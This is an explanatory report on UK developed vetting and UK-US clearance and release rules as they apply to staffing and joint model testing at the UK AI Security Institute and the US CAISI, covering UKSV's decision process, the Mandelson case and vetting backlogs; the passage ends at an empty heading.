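# UK developed vetting, allied security clearances and the staffing and joint testing of the UK and US AI institutes

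## The two institutes and the clearances their work can require

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. Some of the knowledge that makes these tests realistic is secret, and both governments restrict secret material to people with a security clearance. A clearance is an official judgement, after background checks, that a person can be trusted with such material. In Britain the work can require developed vetting (DV), the clearance for frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. Delays in granting DV were serious enough that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported on them in 2023.

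Suppose testers at the two institutes want to know whether a new model can supply a step in making a nerve agent that published chemistry leaves out. Someone has to write the question, and someone who knows the answer has to mark the model's reply. Even the question may be secret, because it reveals which step is hard. A cyber test has the same problem if it relies on a software flaw that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret. Before the testers can work together, someone has to decide whether each may see the model, the questions, the correct answers and the results. The company that built the model usually controls access to it, while the two governments decide who may see each secret document.

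### AISI and CAISI

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, including their abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology.

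Private firms and universities also test models, but in October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that state-backed testers have a particular advantage in national security because they can bring information into a test that outsiders lack. Using that information is also why their work can require clearances. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's results in turn inform its dealings with national security partners and with its counterparts abroad.

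AISI began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still names that department as its parent. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that ministers were sharing out the department's functions and that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, beginning with *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The July changes also move United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the Cabinet Office body that carries out most government vetting, into a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run services at arm's length within the "Cabinet Office Family". AISI, which needs cleared staff, and UKSV, which vets them, will therefore sit under the same department but have different management.

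The US institute has changed its name more often than the UK one. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* records his explanation that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current full name, but NIST's news list uses both CAISI and CAISSI.

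A presidential order probably prompted the latest name change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the order to 29 September 2026, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that it required all executive departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Neither source connects the order to CAISI by name, but the timing fits, since the AI Security Institute's 12 October post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), already used the new name for its American partner.

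CAISI's mandate is wider than AISI's and more openly tied to national interests. NIST makes it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess adversaries' systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British tester who works with CAISI therefore has a scientific partner that is also instructed to defend American commercial interests abroad.

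Public US sources do not make clear how much classified material CAISI's own staff see. NIST's description assigns CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. But the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 support testing in classified environments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, added that evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. This may mean that CAISI arranges access to the companies while people from the defence and intelligence agencies handle much of the classified material.

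Neither body relies on a legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that AISI depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), agreed that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see a model before release. The committee listed the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers have left open whether to legislate. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary", while AISI wrote in a post the same day that it did not want to mandate requirements for developers.

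The American centre also works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under them, some of unreleased models. In June a draft before the House Science Committee proposed a statutory "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Even experts with security clearances cannot test a closed model until its developer gives them access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers need no company's permission to run it. CAISI evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

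The two institutes have cooperated formally since April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and enable transfers of expert staff. The AI Security Institute lists joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and a joint 2026 assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Clearance levels

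Governments classify documents and grant clearances to people. Britain sorts government information into three grades. OFFICIAL covers most everyday business. SECRET is for material whose exposure could seriously damage, for example, military capability or relations with another country. TOP SECRET is for material whose exposure could cause many deaths or directly threaten the country's security. The American grades are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. US officials reserve Top Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

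Britain's lowest level of personnel screening is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), under which the employer checks identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. It is not formally a clearance. The levels above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and developed vetting (DV).

The United States grants clearances by the classification level of the information, so an official holds a Secret or a Top Secret clearance. It separately controls access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that agencies divide into closed compartments, mainly to protect the sources and methods behind it. For access, a person normally needs Top Secret eligibility, a further approval for SCI, and then a briefing into each compartment.

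| UK level | What it is for | Nearest US level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Government work with OFFICIAL material | Basic background check for federal employment | Neither is a clearance for secret material |
| CTC | Posts near people or sites at risk of terrorist attack, or with information useful to terrorists | None | The US has no separate clearance for this purpose |
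| SC | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Secret | A US Secret clearance carries no routine supervised access to Top Secret |
| DV | Frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET | Top Secret, often with SCI access | A DV holder has no automatic right to American compartments, and needs separate briefings for British ones too |

Each government grants clearances under its own rules and for its own posts, so the levels in any row are not equal. A DV holder who arrives at a US agency has no US clearance, and the agency must decide whether to rely on the British decision for the specific purpose.

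### Four conditions for reading a classified document

A clearance makes a person eligible to see secret material in general. A tester must meet four conditions to read a particular document, and different people decide on each.

The first of the four requirements is a clearance at or above the level of the document. Vetting officials and the department that sponsors the post handle this requirement, the only one that vetting can satisfy.

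The reader must also need the information for a task. Whoever holds the document generally judges this "need to know", based on the reader's work. A DV holder at AISI who studies cyberattacks is not entitled to see a TOP SECRET file about nerve agents, however senior their post. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classified information in the United States since 2009, makes need to know a separate requirement, in addition to a favourable decision on eligibility and a signed non-disclosure agreement.

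The agency that produces information can restrict it by nationality with a release marking. The American label NOFORN means "no foreign nationals". REL TO, followed by country codes, means that the agency has approved release to those countries, so a report marked SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR is open to suitably cleared Americans and Britons, but ordinarily not to an AISI researcher whose only nationality is French. Britain has its own label, UK EYES ONLY. If a document has no release marking, an official with authority over foreign disclosure must approve its transfer before allies can see it.

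American writers mark each paragraph as well as the whole document, and the banner at the top generally follows the most restrictive paragraph. One NOFORN paragraph can therefore keep every British reader from seeing a ten-page report. The usual remedy is a second version with that paragraph removed or rewritten. In a joint test, American authors can spare the British side a long wait for the rest of a report by drafting the restricted details as a separate annex.

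A common form of the label is REL TO USA, FVEY, where FVEY stands for the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The partnership grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement to share intercepted communications. A country's membership does not give any individual a clearance, and each country still chooses which documents it releases to the other four.

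The fourth condition is that the reader has a room and, for electronic files, a computer system that security officials have approved for that level of material. For SCI, the US uses a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The room is built to prevent eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside.

This condition is harder to meet for AI testing than for ordinary reading. Typing a secret question into a model sends it to the computers that run the model, and a developer's commercial servers are not normally approved for secret material. The model therefore has to run either on an approved government system or in an approved environment of the developer's own. CAISI's May 2026 agreements include a provision for classified environments. Without something like it, testers could put only unclassified questions to a closed model, even if they held every necessary clearance.

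A British chemist at AISI who holds DV may not open a US report on nerve agents marked SECRET//NOFORN, although her clearance is a grade higher than the report requires. NOFORN bars release to foreign nationals. The bar applies even if the UK government has sent Washington a security assurance, a formal statement that a named person holds a clearance at a given level, and the US has accepted it for a joint test of one model. It also applies if her American colleagues agree that she cannot mark the model's answers without the report, and if she is in an approved room at a terminal approved for TOP SECRET material.

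More vetting would not let her read the report. Her American colleagues cannot show it to her without permission from the agency that wrote it, but they can ask that agency for a version marked SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR. If the agency agrees, she can read that version the same day on the clearance she already has. If it refuses, an American tester can mark those answers alone and pass her the scores, provided the agency will release them.

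## How a developed vetting application is decided

The chemist who could not open the NOFORN report already held DV. Suppose instead that AISI has just offered her the job and that the post needs DV. Her application will start with her employer and spend most of its life inside UKSV. In most cases UKSV's verdict settles the matter, but some departments have had the power to decide for themselves. (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ run their own vetting, so a colleague on loan from GCHQ would arrive with a clearance that UKSV had never handled.)

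### From the sponsor's request to the interview

A candidate cannot apply for developed vetting herself. She needs a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller, who must confirm that her role requires the clearance, according to GovDiff's *United Kingdom Security Vetting applicant* (2024), an archived copy of the official guidance. The application can end at this stage if the sponsor decides that a lower clearance will do, or if the candidate has not lived in Britain for long enough.

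She then fills in detailed questionnaires about her family, past addresses, finances and associations. UK Security Vetting's *Security Clearance Applicant eBook v2* reports that 80% of applications have missing or incorrect data and that 56% of cases include unsuitable referees or wrong contact details. Those figures seem to cover clearances in general, so the rate for DV alone may differ. Such errors rarely cause an application to fail, but someone has to correct them before the case can proceed.

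UKSV next checks records. According to the UK Government's *National security vetting clearance levels*, the records checked for SC include the applicant's employer files (including sick leave), spent and unspent criminal convictions, credit history and Security Service (MI5) records. UKSV can also check other people she names on the form. DV includes the same checks and a closer review of her finances. A debt or an old conviction does not automatically end the case, but an unexplained one may.

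The interview most clearly separates DV from SC, where interviews are exceptional. A vetting officer questions the applicant at length, and UKSV also interviews her character referees by telephone or in person, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. *United Kingdom Security Vetting applicant* (GovDiff, 2022), an earlier version of the official guidance, says officers ask intrusive questions to find out whether applicants are "vulnerable to pressure". It adds that the things people are ashamed of usually have little or no security significance. Concealing them matters more, because a foreign intelligence officer could threaten to expose, for instance, a gambling debt that the chemist has kept secret. That threat loses most of its force once her employer knows about the debt, so lying to the vetting officer can do her more harm than the debt itself. Cases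 also stall at this stage for other reasons, for example when referees or supervisors miss their interviews.

UKSV has a target for how quickly it finishes DV cases. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records that when an MP asked in November 2025 what proportion had finished within 95 days, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that UKSV was meeting its agreed targets. The target almost certainly covers the record checks, the interview and the officer's assessment, which are UKSV's own work. It cannot sensibly include time before the sponsor's request, because UKSV has no case yet. Public sources do not make clear whether it includes time spent waiting for someone else, such as an applicant correcting a form or a referee who does not ring back. If UKSV excludes that time, an applicant could wait far longer than the target for a case that UKSV records as on time.

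### Recommendation and decision

When the enquiries are complete, a vetting officer writes a summary and fills in a form. The UK Government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank excerpt of this form. The officer writes a brief assessment in a free-text box, then ticks one of three levels of concern (low, moderate or high) and one of three outcomes: approve the clearance, approve it with risk management, or deny it.

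Whether UKSV's recommendation is binding depends on the department. Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary (its most senior official), told the Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026 that the Foreign Office was one of a handful of "make recommendation" departments, for which UKSV did all the usual vetting and then gave non-binding advice (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence was not in this group. Little said she had only ever worked in departments that must accept UKSV's recommendation. These evidently include the Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, so for the chemist UKSV's recommendation would in effect be the decision.

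Little traced the Foreign Office's special status to the period after 2017, when ministers began to centralise vetting that the Ministry of Defence had overseen. Almost every Foreign Office post requires DV, and she described the status as a practical way to handle the volume. This does not fully explain it, since the Ministry of Defence presumably also needs many DV clearances and managed without the same freedom. Public sources also do not make clear whether UKSV's processing time ended when it sent its recommendation or when the Foreign Office decided.

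An applicant can receive more outcomes than the three boxes suggest. In a written question about UKSV's guidance pack, which UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) preserves, the Conservative MP Mike Wood listed five:

- clearance
- clearance with aftercare
- clearance with caveats or restrictions
- refusal
- refusal that leads to a review

The last resort after a refusal is the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body set up in 1997. Its role is advisory, according to the UK Government's *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* (2024).

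### Conditions, aftercare and renewal

A restriction limits what the holder may do. A department might keep the chemist away from work on a country where her parents live, or from decisions about a company in which she owns shares. Aftercare is a programme of follow-up checks on a known risk. If she has that gambling debt, her department's security team might ask every six months for proof that she is still repaying it, and can reopen the case if she stops.

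Every DV holder, with or without special conditions, has to report important changes such as a new partner or money trouble. Monitoring holders can't count towards UKSV's target, because it happens after the decision. The department does most of the monitoring, and its line managers have to notice when something is wrong, so the effectiveness of special conditions depends on the people who enforce them.

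DV normally comes up for renewal after seven years. The holder fills in the forms again and UKSV repeats its enquiries. The officer uses the same form as before, on which the favourable boxes read "Approved or Remains Valid" and the unfavourable one "Denied or Withdrawn". A holder can therefore lose a job they have done well for years, although aftercare should have revealed any serious trouble earlier.

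### The Mandelson case

The difference between recommending and deciding was little known until it became a political scandal in 2026. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, had chosen Peter Mandelson, a former Cabinet minister and member of the House of Lords, as ambassador to the United States. In November 2024 the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, advised getting clearance before announcing the appointment, but the government announced it first. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, recounts this from a letter by Sir Olly Robbins, who became the Foreign Office's top official in January 2025.

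Officials then disagreed about whether Mandelson needed vetting at all, since by convention members of the Lords did not require DV. The process seems to have first gone wrong at the sponsor's request, supposedly the simplest step. Beyond the Vote's *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* reports that MPs heard the Cabinet Office had argued against vetting and the Foreign Office had to be "very firm". Little, who had seen emails but no record of conversations, described a reasonable policy discussion in which a Cabinet Office security official advised the Foreign Office to seek DV. The Foreign Office later wrote that both sides had questioned the need for vetting at different points.

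UKSV vetted Mandelson in 36 days, from 23 December 2024 to 28 January 2025, through a priority route that it allows for only about 25 cases a year. That figure comes from a Foreign Office (FCDO) letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026). According to the same letter, the Foreign Office gave him a "Fit and Proper Person" exemption before he was cleared, which let him walk around its main building unaccompanied and use information up to SECRET.

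On 28 January UKSV sent a summary of about ten pages. The officer wrote that the case "presents as a high concern" and recommended denial, but also called it "very borderline" and discussed robust risk management. The officer did not tick the form's box for approval with risk management.

The Foreign Office granted clearance the next day. Ian Collard, its head of security, had not read UKSV's summary. His team briefed him orally, he briefed Robbins, and nobody took a formal note of the meeting. According to Newswav's *'Dismissive approach' from No 10 over Mandelson vetting process, Robbins says*, Robbins told MPs he had heard that UKSV considered the case "borderline" and was "leaning towards recommending that clearance be denied", and that Collard thought the risks manageable. "Leaning towards" is softer than the box the officer had ticked. Collard said he had felt pressure for a quick result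 because the prime minister's office kept contacting Robbins's office, but he did not think this had affected his professional judgement.

The Foreign Office broke no rule by going against the advice. Little told the committee that officials had followed due process, because UKSV's role was to recommend and the Foreign Office's was to decide. But the written record is limited. Collard recorded the decision and some of the conditions in an email, without describing the risks the conditions were meant to address. Little could see why he would not put vetting details on an ordinary email system. *Lord Mandelson* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Commons in June that she could not find any documents about the conditions. In November she was still asking which meetings Mandelson had to stay out of. The police still hold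 some papers, so a fuller account may appear.

Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Robbins has said that the risks in the vetting file were not about Epstein, so the dismissal does not by itself prove UKSV right. UKSV's recommendation became known only because the Commons demanded the papers on the appointment. Little read the summary in late March 2026 and told Starmer at a meeting on 14 April. According to his private secretary's note of the meeting, Starmer had not known that a department could grant clearance against UKSV's advice. Robbins lost his job within days of the meeting.

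### The suspension and the Fulford review

On 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV. It later extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired Court of Appeal judge, completes a review of the vetting system, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Starmer had already changed the rules so that political appointees to diplomatic posts must pass vetting before the government announces their appointment.

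Starmer announced the Fulford review to Parliament on 20 April. The UK Government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026), published on 1 June, calls it a "short review" of the lessons from the Mandelson case. Fulford reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the security minister, and the government has promised to publish a summary of his findings and recommendations, as Jarvis confirmed in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

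By 26 November that summary had not appeared. Thornberry, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), called its absence "a real barrier to progress". It is not public whether Fulford has submitted his report or what he recommended, and the government has not announced that it accepts any of it. Ministers have also cited the review to postpone other answers. Thornberry's committee published its own report on the appointment in July, and the government's October response did not address the recommendations on vetting. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) records that ministers deferred to Fulford instead. The temporary measure introduced in April was therefore still in force more than seven months later, and departments do not know whether they will regain their discretion.

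### Whether removing discretion would slow hiring

The suspension probably has almost no direct effect on AISI. If the Cabinet Office already had to follow UKSV's recommendations, it had no decision-making power to lose. The suspension could still affect AISI indirectly, for instance when AISI wants to borrow a specialist from a department that used to make its own decisions.

The Foreign Office is the best place to look for a larger effect. It told MPs that it went against UKSV "more than one a month", which it described as unusual but not exceptional. That would be at least a dozen people a year. But it admitted that it has no comprehensive figures, and some of these cases could be refusals of people whom UKSV would have approved. No figure exists for government as a whole. Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026) records that Jarvis gave no number when an MP asked how many people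 had taken up vetted posts against UKSV's advice in the past five years.

Even if every one of those Foreign Office decisions favoured the candidate, removing discretion would cause delay only through extra refusals. The vetting itself would have one step fewer, though that step took only a day in Mandelson's case. A department that loses its preferred candidate has to advertise again and send someone new through the same checks. That might take some months for a generalist post, but there may be no second candidate for a post that needs one of the few people who understand both nerve agents and language models. Specialists with long international careers may also be more likely to have borderline files, because they have more foreign contacts for a vetting officer to worry about.

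Robbins made a similar case for discretion, calling DV "a risk judgment", especially for senior people with long careers. His argument has some merit. A vetting officer studies the person, but the department knows which files that person will open and who will supervise them, so it is better placed to say whether a restriction would work.

The opposing security case seems stronger to me, at least for decisions to grant clearance against advice. A department that wants a post filled is not well placed to judge the risk of filling it, and the pressure Collard described shows how this can happen at the top of government. A common standard also matters, because DV holders move between departments and a lenient decision in one can become a risk in another. Foreign governments that rely on a British clearance also cannot easily tell whether UKSV supported it.

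Much of what went wrong in January 2025 was that the people deciding had not read the advice and did not write down their reasons. A reasonable middle course would be to require them to do both, which would address this without abolishing discretion. Alternatively, UKSV could keep the final decision but ask the department what restrictions it can enforce before deciding. This would add some days to difficult cases and might clear a few candidates whom UKSV would otherwise refuse. It would also settle who is responsible, since ministers still say that departments are accountable for vetting risks even though UKSV's recommendations bind them.

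The chemist will probably have to wait before she can start. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Sir Chris Wormald, then Cabinet Secretary, told MPs that people joining from outside the civil service normally get clearance after they are appointed but before they sign a contract. Exemptions like Mandelson's can shorten the wait for access to material up to SECRET. Asked how many exemptions the Foreign Office granted in 2025, its minister replied only that the government does not comment on security matters (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

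## How long developed vetting takes, and why it slowed

UKSV probably now finishes most new developed vetting cases in about three months, but the government no longer publishes the figures that would confirm this. The fullest public account is the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which covers UKSV's worst period. Ministers say UKSV has since recovered, and the last percentages they released, for early 2024, support that claim for new cases.

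### What the 95 days count

At the time of the audit, UKSV aimed to finish 85% of routine DV cases within 95 days, and 85% of the two lower checks (CTC and SC) within 25. These are net days, which exclude any time a case spends with a third party that UKSV cannot directly control. UKSV also keeps a gross count that includes this time, but the auditors published only net figures. They did not say who counts as a third party. Another agency searching its records presumably does, and a referee who has not replied may too. A case that UKSV records as 90 net days could therefore have kept the chemist waiting for 125.

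UKSV's count of the time taken also seems to end when it hands a case to a body that makes its own decision, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) did in 2024. According to ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, ONR took 12 days on average over the previous decade to assess a case after receiving UKSV's findings, but 38 days in the latest year. It aimed to finish within "a further 95 days", so its time was added to UKSV's. The chemist should avoid this extra wait if, as seems likely, the Cabinet Office has to follow UKSV's recommendations.

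The target also sets no limit on how long the slowest 15% of cases can take. UKSV received about 17,900 DV requests a year between 2018-19 and the audit, so about 2,700 people a year could wait any length of time beyond 95 days without UKSV missing its target.

### The slump of 2021 and 2022

UKSV met its target of finishing 85% of DV cases on time in only 20 of the 68 months from April 2017 to November 2022, and in none after May 2021. It finished 7% of cases on time in April 2022 and 54% in November.

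Adding together the auditors' narrower bands gives the following shares of new DV cases, in net days:

| Financial year | Within 95 days | 96 to 180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 86.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| 2020-21 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 2021-22 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| 2022-23 (April to November) | 34.0% | 36.6% | 29.5% |

The last row looks the worst, although UKSV was working much faster that year than the year before. The percentages cover only the cases UKSV finishes, so a case that has waited seven months counts as late only when UKSV closes it. A vetting service can therefore score better by leaving its oldest cases open than by closing them. The National Audit Office recommended new measures that would avoid "perverse incentives".

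A better guide to the state of the service is the number of cases in hand, which peaked at 14,600 in June 2022. UKSV had no definition of a backlog, so the auditors made one. It relies on a standard result about queues:

cases in hand = cases arriving per day × days each case takes

At 17,900 cases a year, about 49 arrive each day. If each takes the target of 95 days, UKSV will have about 4,700 in progress at any time, even without delays. The auditors counted everything above that as backlog, which peaked at 9,900 cases. Their calculation works only with calendar days (95 working days would give about 6,800 cases), so the target appears to be a little over three months rather than more than four.

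The estimate is rough. A service that finishes 85% of cases within 95 days will average well below 95 days. Judging by the auditors' bands, the average for new cases in 2019-20 was probably about 70 days, and at that speed UKSV would need only about 3,400 cases in hand. That suggests the true backlog was larger than 9,900. But cases waiting for a third party remain in hand without adding any net days, which suggests the backlog was smaller.

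Alex Chisholm, then the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, told MPs that UKSV had completed about 800 DV cases in December 2021 and more than 2,000 in December 2022, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Performance of the UK Security Vetting Service* (2023). Clearing the backlog of 14,600 cases would have taken a year and a half at the December 2021 rate and a little over seven months at the December 2022 rate. New applicants had shorter waits because UKSV processed their cases ahead of renewals.

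### Why the queue grew

Demand for DV rose by 57% in 2021-22. UKSV's customers, the departments and companies that pay for its services, send it forecasts each October for the following financial year. They underestimated their DV needs in 11 months out of 12. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that customers had not foreseen how much recruitment would restart after the pandemic, or how many civil servants would change jobs. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then led several departments to require higher clearances for more of their staff.

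The 57% increase is measured from a year when the pandemic had reduced demand, and it includes renewals that the government had postponed. In 2018 the government extended low-risk clearances due for renewal by a year to help UKSV through an earlier slump in performance. It did the same in 2019, and in 2020 it extended every clearance due for renewal. UKSV's better results in earlier years were partly due to these postponements. Most of the postponed renewals came due together in 2021-22, just as new applications surged. UKSV did not then record which requests were new and which were renewals, so it could not tell how large the increase would be.

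UKSV also had too few staff. In April 2021 it had the equivalent of 669 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 985. By November 2022 it had 877, but its estimate had risen to 1,145, so the gap had narrowed only from 316 to 268. A Cabinet Office recruitment freeze had restricted hiring until UKSV received a partial exemption in December 2021. UKSV also has to vet and train recruits before they can help. It told the auditors that one of its own reforms, taking over more final decisions from departments, had also drawn staff away from ordinary casework.

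UKSV's computer system, which dated from 2014, slowed its staff because it often stopped working and left them to do by hand much of what software should have done. Patricia Dreghorn, UKSV's chief executive, told MPs that the system accepted incomplete forms, whereas a government tax or driving licence website would not let the user continue. The Cabinet Office had planned to replace it by February 2020 for £19 million. That project went £9 million over budget without the necessary approval, and the department wrote off £2.5 million. The department had to extend the old system's support contract three times, at a cost of £10.2 million for the two years to February 2024.

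The National Audit Office did not say how much each cause contributed. The timing suggests that the shortage of staff and the poor software were long-standing weaknesses that the rise in demand exposed. UKSV had been short of staff since its creation in 2017, and it met its targets for most of 2020-21 largely because the pandemic had reduced applications.

### What the remedies cost

UKSV began a recovery plan in January 2022. The most effective part was probably the decision to put new applicants first, though this meant longer waits for people renewing their clearances. From 1 July 2022 UKSV again extended most DV clearances by a year, apart from high-risk ones. The number of outstanding cases fell by 2,900 between June and November, but the extensions accounted for 1,200 of these, so about two-fifths of the improvement was postponed work. For cases already in the system, the average net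 time fell from 177 days in April to 98 in November for new applicants, but rose from 190 to 255 for renewals. By then UKSV had loosened its target for renewals from 95 days to 200, but still missed it.

Postponing renewals was a sensible way to get people into jobs, because someone renewing a clearance is usually already at work, while a new recruit may be unable to start. Devine told MPs that the choice was between waiting nine months for a person to begin a critical job and extending a clearance that had raised no concerns for seven years. But a renewal is meant to find out what has changed in those years, and the other safeguards were weak at the time. DV holders and their managers had completed only about half of the annual appraisal forms due between December 2020 and December 2022. UKSV had also missed its target for scheduled aftercare checks in every month since April 2018. Dreghorn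 said that UKSV ran automated data checks on people whose renewals it had postponed, and opened a full case if anything worrying appeared. Nobody has published evidence on how well this worked, and the auditors did not examine whether vetting catches the people it should.

UKSV also lets each customer mark up to 3% of its requests as priority cases. For DV, the target was to finish 95% of these within 30 days, which UKSV met in 23 of the 60 months to March 2022. In April 2022 it lowered the target to 90%, which it then met consistently. In 2022-23 it prioritised 4.9% of DV cases, because it fast-tracked work connected with Ukraine in addition to the 3%. Prioritising some cases delays others, so the system works only if few cases are prioritised. Three per cent of 17,900 is about 540 cases a year across all customers, so the 25 or so places a year on the route that Peter Mandelson used were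 probably the Foreign Office's own share or part of a narrower scheme.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the delays drove candidates away. Cancelled DV requests were 19% higher from April to November 2022 than a year earlier, and UKSV told the auditors that the most likely reason for any cancellation was that the person had found another job. Devine later found that 146 of the 216 cancellations in October and 125 of the 202 in November were renewals, so most of these people already had posts. Some had retired or moved to work that did not need DV. He added that cancellations had not risen as a share of all cases, and that he saw no evidence that vetting was losing good candidates.

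His figures weaken the auditors' explanation, but they cover only two months, and about 70 new applicants a month still dropped out for reasons he could describe only in general terms. The figures also exclude anyone who turned down a job on hearing how long vetting would take. Ministers were hearing complaints, and 33 of the 62 letters they sent about vetting between October 2020 and October 2022 concerned delayed clearances or their effect on jobs and recruitment.

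### The recovery and the end of the transformation programme

The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, published its report on vetting on 12 May 2023. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *Committee of Public Accounts publish report* (2023), the committee concluded that the Cabinet Office had "failed to get a grip" of vetting and that UKSV could not deliver timely clearances with the staff it had. The committee was also worried that renewals had been repeatedly deferred. In *MPs doubt Cabinet Office's ability to fix security-vetting failings*, Dunton (2023) reported that the MPs accused the department of "blocking" reform.

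The government accepted the committee's recommendations. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2023), published that July, said that ministers had agreed a temporary surge of staff, including people from the tax authority, and that UKSV would have renewals under control by the end of March 2024. This was slower than MPs had heard in February, when Dreghorn expected to deal with the DV renewals by October 2023.

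New cases recovered first, in June 2023, followed by the lower checks in November and renewals the next spring, according to *Vetting better* (Dreghorn, 2024). Dreghorn credits a larger workforce, but also describes changes to the work, such as central booking of interviews and more use of digital written testimony. As UKSV's chief executive, she is not a neutral judge of its recovery, but the published figures support her account of new cases. UKSV finished 91.22% of them within 95 days in December 2023, according to Parallel Parliament, and a later ministerial answer on the same site gives 93.48% for 29 February 2024.

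The figures for renewals were 8.62% and 13.78%, but a service clearing its oldest cases would produce figures this low. Dreghorn says UKSV completed record numbers in January and February 2024, and most of those people would have been waiting much longer than 95 days. The fairer test was whether UKSV would deal promptly with renewals submitted after it had cleared the old ones. Ministers expected it to finish renewals submitted from 1 April 2024 within 95 days, instead of the looser 200-day target. They have never published the percentage it finished in that time.

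The recovery relied on extra staff and simpler procedures because the larger reform failed. UKSV's Vetting Transformation Programme, which began in 2020, was supposed to replace the software, match clearance levels more closely to the grades of classified documents, and replace most seven-year renewals with continuous checks. In September 2021 UKSV asked the Cabinet Office's approvals board for £71.6 million over three years and received £3.4 million in interim funding. The board then funded the contractors for a few months at a time because it doubted that UKSV could deliver the programme. Three reviews in 2022 raised similar doubts.

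The Cabinet Office closed the programme in 2024. In a letter quoted in *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* (Dunton, 2024), Catherine Little told MPs that UKSV's customers could not afford it and preferred smaller improvements. The government's projects watchdog endorsed the closure. UKSV would instead work on simpler policy, better digital security and stronger checks, including trial searches of the Police National Database. The programme's unspent money was to go back to the customers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025).

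Closing a programme that had produced so little was reasonable, but it is somewhat unclear how UKSV would cope with another surge. The plan in 2023 was for staffing to return to normal once the extra workers had cleared the backlog, and new vetting officers take a long time to train. Automation would help with the record checks but would do less for DV, where officers still have to interview applicants and follow up their answers.

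### What ministers say now

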